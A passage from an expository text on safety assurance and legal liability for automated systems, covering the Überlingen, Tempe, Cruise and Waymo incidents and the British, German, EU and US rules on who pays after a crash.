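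When people assign blame, they clearly take mistakes into account, so contribution matters to them. But they do not reliably adjust for whether the person who made the mistake could have done better, which Porter and colleagues treat as a condition of moral responsibility.

### When a supervisor counts as a safeguard

A developer who relies on a supervisor to control a hazard should have to show in the safety case that:

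- the supervisor will learn of the hazard even if the machine has not detected it;
- a slow but plausible response, together with network delay and braking, still prevents the harm;
- the machine stays safe while it waits for help, including when the whole fleet calls at once;
- supervisors practise the intervention often enough to keep the skill, and can do it late in a long shift.

The hauler in dust fails the second test by a wide margin. If the supervisor takes 5.8 seconds to respond and the network adds a 1-second delay, the hauler travels about 41 m before it brakes and 50 m before it stops. The engineers should therefore give the supervisor no credit for this hazard and set the probability of failed correction to 1. They can still rely on the supervisor to recover a hauler that has stopped safely, because a late response then mainly reduces production. Colley and colleagues cite a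 similar argument by Cummings and colleagues, who consider it unsafe for a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds and would limit remote takeover to vehicles that are moving slowly or have already pulled over.

As with the car driver earlier, about 30 tests without a miss would support the claim that supervisors correct nine out of ten failures. The tests should be unannounced, take place during ordinary shifts, and include failures that trigger no alarm and times when dust obscures the cameras.

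## Accident investigations and operating records

Nobody can prepare for a real accident the way participants prepare for an experiment, and recordings often let investigators reconstruct what happened to within a second. The agencies that wrote the official reports on the collisions at Überlingen and Tempe investigate to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. US law bars anyone from using a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report as evidence in a civil claim for damages over the accident. The causes these agencies name therefore do not settle who is morally or legally responsible.

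### Überlingen: opposite instructions to one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany. Both were at about 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which works independently of controllers. If two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

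| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | The crew begin to descend; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
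| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb"; the crew keep descending | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. A co-pilot in the Tupolev, who had no official role on that flight, had pointed out twice that TCAS was indicating a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come first.

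Neither TCAS unit showed any sign of a malfunction. The controller's order was a normal way to separate two aircraft, although he gave it too late to keep them the required distance apart. The danger came from the combination of his order and the TCAS instructions. TCAS gives the two crews matching instructions, and it can separate the aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite of what it instructs. The controller could not take this into account because no automatic link sent the TCAS instructions to Zurich. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the instruction, when the co-pilot was back in his seat and the frequency was free. The controller did not notice the report, which another transmission partly overlapped.

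Assurance therefore failed at the level of the system of systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the rules for both pilots and controllers, came closest to being the integrator, but its rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual also contradicted itself. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but its description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The crew had completed TCAS training, but not in a simulator, because the available simulators lacked TCAS equipment. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else.

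Several other safeguards should have caught the conflict earlier. A second controller on duty had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller did not know that work on the radar system had removed the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting courses. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out of service for more than 11 minutes, and the backup line had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning from his system two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport. An engineer who multiplied the usual failure rates of these safeguards would have badly underestimated the risk that night.

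Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the control centre, accepted that it had not been operating its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Much of the controller's difficulty came from decisions that Skyguide had made or tolerated, but in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision murdered him. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

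### Tempe: six seconds of changing classifications

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any pedestrian crossing. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself under the supervision of Rafaela Vasquez, who was sitting in the driver's seat. The vehicle's records, published in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contain this sequence:

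| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
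| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; the software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

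The sensors had detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 m away. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement each time it reclassified her, and it failed to predict that she would walk into the SUV's lane. Uber's design also made no provision for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. This was a gap in the requirements, since supervisors told the investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

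Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second because it was worried about violent stops for false alarms. During this second, the software could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over, but the system did not alert the supervisor when the suppression began. Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the vehicle would slow gradually and hit the person at nearly full speed.

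Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. When the emergency began, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 m from the point of impact. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up. If the SUV had started braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 37 km/h, but the software had to recognise the danger earlier to prevent the collision.

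The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. After the accident, Uber resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

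### The supervisor, the company and the state

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. On the previous lap of the route, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same street without incident. Before the collision, she looked down for about five seconds and looked back at the road only one second before impact. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive.

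The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It found that she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. An operator relying on the vehicle's alert would have had only 0.2 seconds to react.

The investigators also found that Uber had made Vasquez's inattention more likely and more dangerous. The company originally put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, it gave both tasks to a single supervisor with a tablet, which allowed it to run more vehicles. A camera recorded the supervisors, but managers seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In less than a year, these checks identified 18 supervisors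 who had broken the company's phone ban. There was no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

Arizona did not require companies to show how they would manage the risks before testing on its roads. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and the regulator had no adequate process for evaluating them. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and her impairment by drugs. It asked the federal regulator to make the self-assessments compulsory.

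Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment. In March 2019, the prosecutor Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her letter, but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

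According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the driver's lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television programme. They said it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that an accident was only a matter of time once Uber had left supervisors alone in the vehicles.

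Vasquez does not fully fit the definition of a liability sink, because she could have watched the road and would then probably have prevented the death. It is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on her attention to make up for the software's weaknesses, without checking whether she was a dependable safeguard. It had also removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that could have compensated for a lapse. The main failure of assurance was therefore at the level of the complete machine, including its supervisor.

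### Roles missing from a bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle. The threats that could lead to it and the barriers meant to stop them are on the left, and its possible consequences and the barriers meant to limit them are on the right. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) drew one for the Tempe accident in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*. They chose this method over others, such as fault trees, because a bow-tie can name the role responsible for each barrier.

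The event in the middle of the diagram was a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. The barriers included classification, path prediction, braking and intervention by the supervisor. Notes next to the barriers listed what had weakened them, such as the supervisor's distraction and Uber's failure to monitor her. The diagram named three roles: Uber, the supervisor and the emergency services.

The diagram did not show the regulators, the lawmakers or the company directors who had pressured staff to deliver. The second supervisor appeared only indirectly, as someone who was no longer in the vehicle. This is a weakness of the method, because engineers normally draw the barriers that exist and can easily leave out an approval process that was missing, even if it would have forced Uber to justify its other decisions.

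The researchers then went through each of the NTSB's findings and asked who had which duty, whether the problem had contributed to the accident and whether anyone was liable. Of the 11 findings they counted as causal, six concerned Uber, three concerned regulators or lawmakers, one concerned the supervisor and one concerned the pedestrian. The counts show that the criminal case covered little of the investigators' account, but they do not measure shares of responsibility, since some findings overlap and one may have mattered far more than another.

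The second analysis also showed that some duties depended on others. For example, the supervisor needed suitable training from Uber, and Uber had no specific regulatory duty to produce a safety assessment. Ryan and colleagues later used York's responsibility notation to diagram how poor risk assessment led to a late warning, which increased the supervisor's burden. They regard Uber's settlement with the family as a missed opportunity because no court examined who was liable in civil law for an accident of this kind.

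The comparison is somewhat biased against the bow-tie. The researchers already had the accident report, and their second analysis started from a list that included the regulators' failings. An experienced team could also add an "independent approval" barrier to a bow-tie and mark it as absent. The study shows that engineers can overlook such roles if they work only from the technical barriers, but not that an analysis of duties would have found those roles before the accident.

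### Cruise: a fallback that caused further injury

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

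The pedestrian was crossing against a red signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, threw her into the Cruise car's lane and left the scene. Almost two seconds before that collision, the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

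The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car could have avoided her if it had started braking then, but it sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 30 km/h. It then ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over.

The car's fallback was to pull over, which is sensible after a light collision from the side because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software had misclassified this collision as a side impact, although the car had hit the pedestrian with its front bumper. The car dragged her for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, while one of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. A wheel then began to spin because her body was holding the car back, and the software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up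 to 30 m.

According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car's software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers, not a malfunction. Some Cruise staff considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an unusual event. Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact without finding out what had happened.

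The most serious assurance failure was at the level of the complete machine. To choose the right fallback, the car had to diagnose the collision with the same sensors and software that had just lost track of the pedestrian, so one weakness affected both collision avoidance and the fallback. A simpler rule would have been safer. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's second paper on the accident, suggests that a car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

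Remote assistance connected to the car only after the pullover had begun. A supervisor could not have intervened during the twentieth of a second in which the car stood still. Koopman concludes that the remote assistants seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

Cruise's managers then damaged the company further by how they informed the authorities. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. The staff who briefed the officials intended to show them the full video and rely on it to disclose the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented the officials from seeing the video properly,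 and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, so this account of the company's intentions comes mainly from its employees and documents.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists five state and federal bodies that were investigating the company, including the US Department of Justice. Unlike in Tempe, the consequences fell mainly on the company and its managers, partly because there was no supervisor in the car to blame. But the authorities acted largely because of what Cruise failed to disclose, so the suspension is poor evidence of how they would have judged the fallback alone.

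### Waymo's fleet in a power cut and on the freeway

The Cruise accident involved a single car, but the cars in a fleet share software, remote assistants and city streets. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

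This was an emergent hazard. A car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction is being cautious, and an assistant who answers requests in turn is doing the job correctly. A safety case for one car could easily treat the delay as harmless, but dozens of cars waiting at once can block buses, fire engines and one another. Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was much smaller. After the incident, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help.

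The Cruise accident and the power cut therefore call for different uses of remote assistance. After a collision with a pedestrian, a car should wait for a human, because such collisions are rare and moving could kill someone. It should be able to handle a dark traffic light without help, because the same power cut affects hundreds of junctions. Requiring human confirmation in every doubtful situation would make each car more cautious, but it would also make the fleet more likely to fail when many cars need help at once. The fan-out estimate would not reveal this problem because it is based on cars calling for help one at a time.

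US senator Edward Markey also conducted an inquiry into remote assistance in 2026. To judge whether a service is safe, an investigator would need to know how long cars wait during the busiest minutes of an emergency and what they do while they wait.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept operating on city streets, where they were providing more than half a million rides a week.

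A human driver who misses a closure sign is usually making an individual mistake, but if one driverless car cannot interpret a closure, others with the same software may well fail in the same way. The closure also tested whether the cars could recognise a change in their operating domain, which SACE requires developers to demonstrate. California responded more quickly than authorities did in the Tempe and Cruise cases, where one pedestrian had already died and another had been severely injured. A performance indicator should count events such as entering a closed road, even when no collision occurs.

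### Correlated failures and a good average

The same Fortune article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is far stronger evidence about ordinary driving than a few dozen simulated scenarios or one frightening video. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but a slightly generous choice alone probably wouldn't explain a reduction this large.

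The figure covers only injury crashes, so it excludes the freeway incidents, which involved no collisions. A stalled taxi could also contribute to a death by delaying an ambulance, without being involved in a crash. The figure provides little evidence about deaths because human drivers, at roughly one death per 100 million miles, would have had only about three over this distance, too few for a precise comparison.

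Correlated failures are a further problem, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. As an invented example, suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls for one hour in every 10,000. If the cars stall independently, an average of 0.1 cars are stalled at any time, and the probability that five or more are stalled at once is less than one in 10 million. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 cars for the same hour, once in every 10,000 hours, the average is still 0.1, but the whole fleet blocks the city's streets about every 14 months.

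A large fleet can also have a disaster and still keep a good average. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars covered. An 82% reduction leaves 180. If a faulty software update then caused another 100 in one afternoon, the total would be 280, still 72% fewer than for human drivers. The company could truthfully publish that figure, but few cities would let the fleet resume service the next morning.

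Miles driven provide good evidence about hazards that each car encounters separately, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, but not about hazards that affect the whole fleet at once. For those, the relevant sample is the number of power cuts, network failures or software releases that the fleet has experienced. If fleet-wide failures occur independently and at a constant rate, a company that operates for three years without one can be 95% confident only that they occur less than once a year. The result is the same for 100 cars as for 10,000, although the larger fleet has driven a hundred times as far and would cause much more disruption if it failed.

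Engineers can collect better evidence about failures that affect many cars at once by creating the conditions for them, for instance by cutting the connection to part of the fleet or simulating a city without traffic lights. They can also limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few cars first. Neither precaution would much change the number of injury crashes in a normal year.

### Why investigations favour rare, severe events

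Investigators have limited time, and a death creates public demand for answers and a legal reason to preserve the evidence. After the Cruise accident, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers collected and reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. No company would investigate a minor fault, such as a car waiting too long at a junction, in that much depth. Severe accidents are therefore the best-documented failures of autonomous systems, but they are not representative of failures in general.

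Most severe accidents also require several safeguards to fail together. If a supervisor looks up in time, the software's mistake usually results in only a log entry. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test vehicle. A manager who looked only at this list could have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. The supervisors' encounters with people crossing the road would have been more informative, because each successful takeover prevented a crash and so kept a weakness in the software off the list.

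Investigators also work backwards from a known outcome, which can make every earlier event seem decisive. The NTSB could establish that Uber removed a safeguard when it removed the second supervisor, but it could not calculate from one accident how many deaths a second supervisor would prevent per million miles. That would require records from many drives with one supervisor and many with two, including how often the supervisors looked away and how often they intervened.

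Aviation partly corrects this bias by investigating events in which nobody was hurt. Swiss investigators had already examined an incident from May 2001, fourteen months before Überlingen, in which aircraft under the same controller came closer together than the rules allowed. The equivalent for a quarry would be to examine every time a hauler stopped within a few metres of a person, and to record how many times haulers passed people safely.

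## Statutes, verdicts and legal proposals

Courts have to settle who is liable for an accident, a question investigators can leave open. The result depends on where the accident happens and sometimes on whether anyone was in the driver's seat. After the same software error, the car's insurer might pay first in Britain or Germany, while a Florida jury would divide the cost among the parties it found at fault.

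### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, of which negligence is the main example, the injured person has to prove that someone's carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, a person or company has to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Product liability lies between the two. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but the manufacturer is then liable without any proof of carelessness. For a faulty design, proving the defect often means showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to showing that the engineers were careless.

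The difference between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for learned components. Suppose a driverless car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the car injures her. In a negligence case, she has to show that a careful developer would have done better, which requires experts and access to test records. If the law makes the insurer strictly liable, she only has to show that the car caused the accident. She is compensated sooner, but nobody has to find out why the detector missed her.

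### Britain: the insurer pays first

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* imposes strict liability. Its rules on automated vehicles have been in force since April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp. If an insured automated vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the people inside. The insurer pays less if the victim was also at fault. For example, a pedestrian who bears a quarter of the blame for injuries worth £400,000 would receive £300,000.

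The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone who was liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer whose detector was defective. It still has to prove the defect or negligence, but it can afford experts more easily than an injured pedestrian can. If nobody was negligent and nothing was defective, the insurer bears the loss and presumably passes it on through premiums.

The act also gives owners a reason to look after the software. A policy may exclude injuries to an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. If the accident injures someone else, the insurer must pay the victim but can recover the money from the insured person.

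### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The 2018 act settles compensation but does not establish who has to keep the vehicle safe. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns that duty through an authorisation scheme. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, in stated places and circumstances, without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. These places and circumstances are a legal version of the operating domain. The act divides responsibility among three parties.

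| Party | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, such as the manufacturer | Must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the conditions for self-driving |
| Licensed operator | Must detect and respond to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge |
| User-in-charge, who sits at the controls but is not driving | Commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself |

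The user's immunity covers offences such as speeding by the software, but not being drunk at the controls. It also ends if the vehicle issues a takeover request and the user has not taken over by the deadline. The authorisation requirements must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that this deadline leaves enough time and that the vehicle remains safe if nobody responds. If the vehicle then fails to handle the situation safely, for example by stopping somewhere dangerous, the user keeps the immunity for the resulting offence. This rule is sensible given the takeover experiments, because a slow response does not automatically make the user responsible for a bad fallback.

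The regulator can suspend an authorisation, impose a fine, or order a company to correct a problem or compensate road users. Companies commit a crime if they give the regulator false safety information or withhold information they had to provide. The maximum sentence is 5 years in prison, or 14 years if the information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A company may have to nominate an individual responsible for the information. That person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions.

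Most of the Automated Vehicles Act was not yet in operation in December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the rules against tampering with vehicles have covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026. A permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. The law firm CMS expects the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

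### The draft Statement of Safety Principles

The government cannot authorise any automated vehicle until Parliament approves a Statement of Safety Principles. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's design limits. The self-driving entity would be responsible for ensuring its vehicles comply.

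The proposed minimum safety standard is that of "careful and competent human drivers". The department considers this higher than the standard of an average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. But members of the public at its workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. British criminal law already uses almost the same words to define careless driving, so courts have experience of applying them to people, though not to software.

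The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. It prefers to assess behaviour, which allows a decision before release.

The sixth principle includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so good average safety would not excuse a weakness like SMIRK's with the construction worker. The draft does not cover the handover of control to a user-in-charge, which the department intends to address elsewhere in the scheme.

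### London's taxis and the empty seat

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London. The software drives, but a licensed driver sits at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. The driver must therefore stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. New permits would allow trials without a driver, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application.

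This arrangement may put the taxis outside the 2018 act, which treats a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. London's drivers have to monitor theirs. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that the insurer's strict liability would probably not apply, although this depends on the driver's duties and the vehicle's operating mode, not just on someone being in the seat. Until the authorisation scheme replaces it, an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves also determines which vehicles the act covers at all, and a private hire licence does not put a car on that list.

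A pedestrian injured by one of these taxis might therefore have to prove that the driver was negligent. This would be fairly easy if the driver had been looking at a phone. But if the software swerved without warning and left the driver one second to react, the driver could well have been careful and still too late, since the average takeover time in the experiments was 2.7 seconds. The pedestrian would then have to prove that the software was defective or that its developer had been careless.

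The pedestrian would have a simpler claim if the car were authorised and had nobody at the wheel, although a good safety driver should make the accident less likely. The safety driver is also in a worse position than a user-in-charge, because the immunity in the 2024 act will apply only to authorised vehicles. Parliament could remove the pedestrian's disadvantage by extending the insurer's strict liability to supervised cars whenever the software is driving.

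### Germany's technical supervisor

German law does not have this gap. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it at their own expense, is strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation, whether a person or software was driving. The keeper is not liable in cases of force majeure, but a software fault does not count as one. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. If an autonomous vehicle kills or injures people, the limit on the keeper's strict liability is €10 million per accident, twice the ordinary limit.

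Since July 2021, the same act has allowed vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available. This has to be a natural person, who will usually work remotely and has four main duties:

- to assess manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue, and approve one only if the available data are sufficient and it would not endanger traffic;
- to switch off the autonomous driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
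- to evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures needed for safety;
- to contact the occupants immediately and make the situation safe if the vehicle has stopped as a fallback.

Most of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the supervisor does not have to watch a screen continuously for rare mistakes. This role fits the evidence on vigilance much better than that of a London safety driver. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and if it would endanger people, reject it and move to a safe stop.

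However, the act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so several cars signalling at once could still overload one person.

Under German law, a supervisor who makes a mistake is personally liable only if the victim can prove negligence, whereas a conventional driver is presumed to be at fault until the driver proves otherwise. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, which limits how much a supervisor who becomes a liability sink would have to pay. A prosecutor could still charge a careless supervisor with negligent injury.

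### The new European rules on defective products

Whoever has paid the victim may want to recover the money from the manufacturer. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products, so two identical cars could fall under different laws.

The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause is an update, or the lack of a safety update, that was under its control. This matters for cars whose detectors change every few months. A court assessing a product must also consider the product's ability to continue learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

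The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

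Manufacturers may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Undiscovered weaknesses in learned components will probably lead to disputes about the defence. A developer could hardly use it for a failure involving crouching pedestrians, since anyone could have tested for that.

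A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who claim that someone was at fault, for instance in how they used an AI system. It provided for disclosure of evidence and a presumption that certain breaches of duty had influenced the system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters little to a pedestrian hit by a car in Germany, where the vehicle's keeper is already strictly liable, but more to a patient harmed by a clinic's misuse of a prediction tool, whose claim remains under national rules on fault.

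### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, state law rather than a national rule determines who pays after an accident with an automated car, and juries have considerable freedom. The best-known verdict concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla blamed the driver's distraction and denied that the crash had anything to do with Autopilot. McGee had already settled a separate lawsuit.

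Tesla often uses this argument, and it has worked at least once. Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not at fault. But the victims in the Benavides case had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

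In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's payments as follows:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation covers only Tesla's third of the responsibility, so the total loss was about $129 million ($42.6 million ÷ 0.33). Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up 82% of what Tesla has to pay, so the split of fault determined only the other 18%.

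Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that she considered the evidence more than sufficient and found no new arguments in Tesla's request. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla also argued that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would owe 3 × $42.6 million + $42.6 million, or about $170 million.

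The case is now before a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argued there in September that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that in November Tesla again attributed the crash to the driver's recklessness. The court could still reduce or overturn the award.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame an inattentive driver and still hold the manufacturer liable for a design that made inattention more likely. It is one decision about a driver-assistance system, and other juries need not follow it. But a company that relies on human attention as a safeguard can no longer assume that a driver's distraction will be a complete defence. No jury weighed the supervisor's conduct against the company's after the Tempe accident.

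### Safety cases and remote assistants in American proposals

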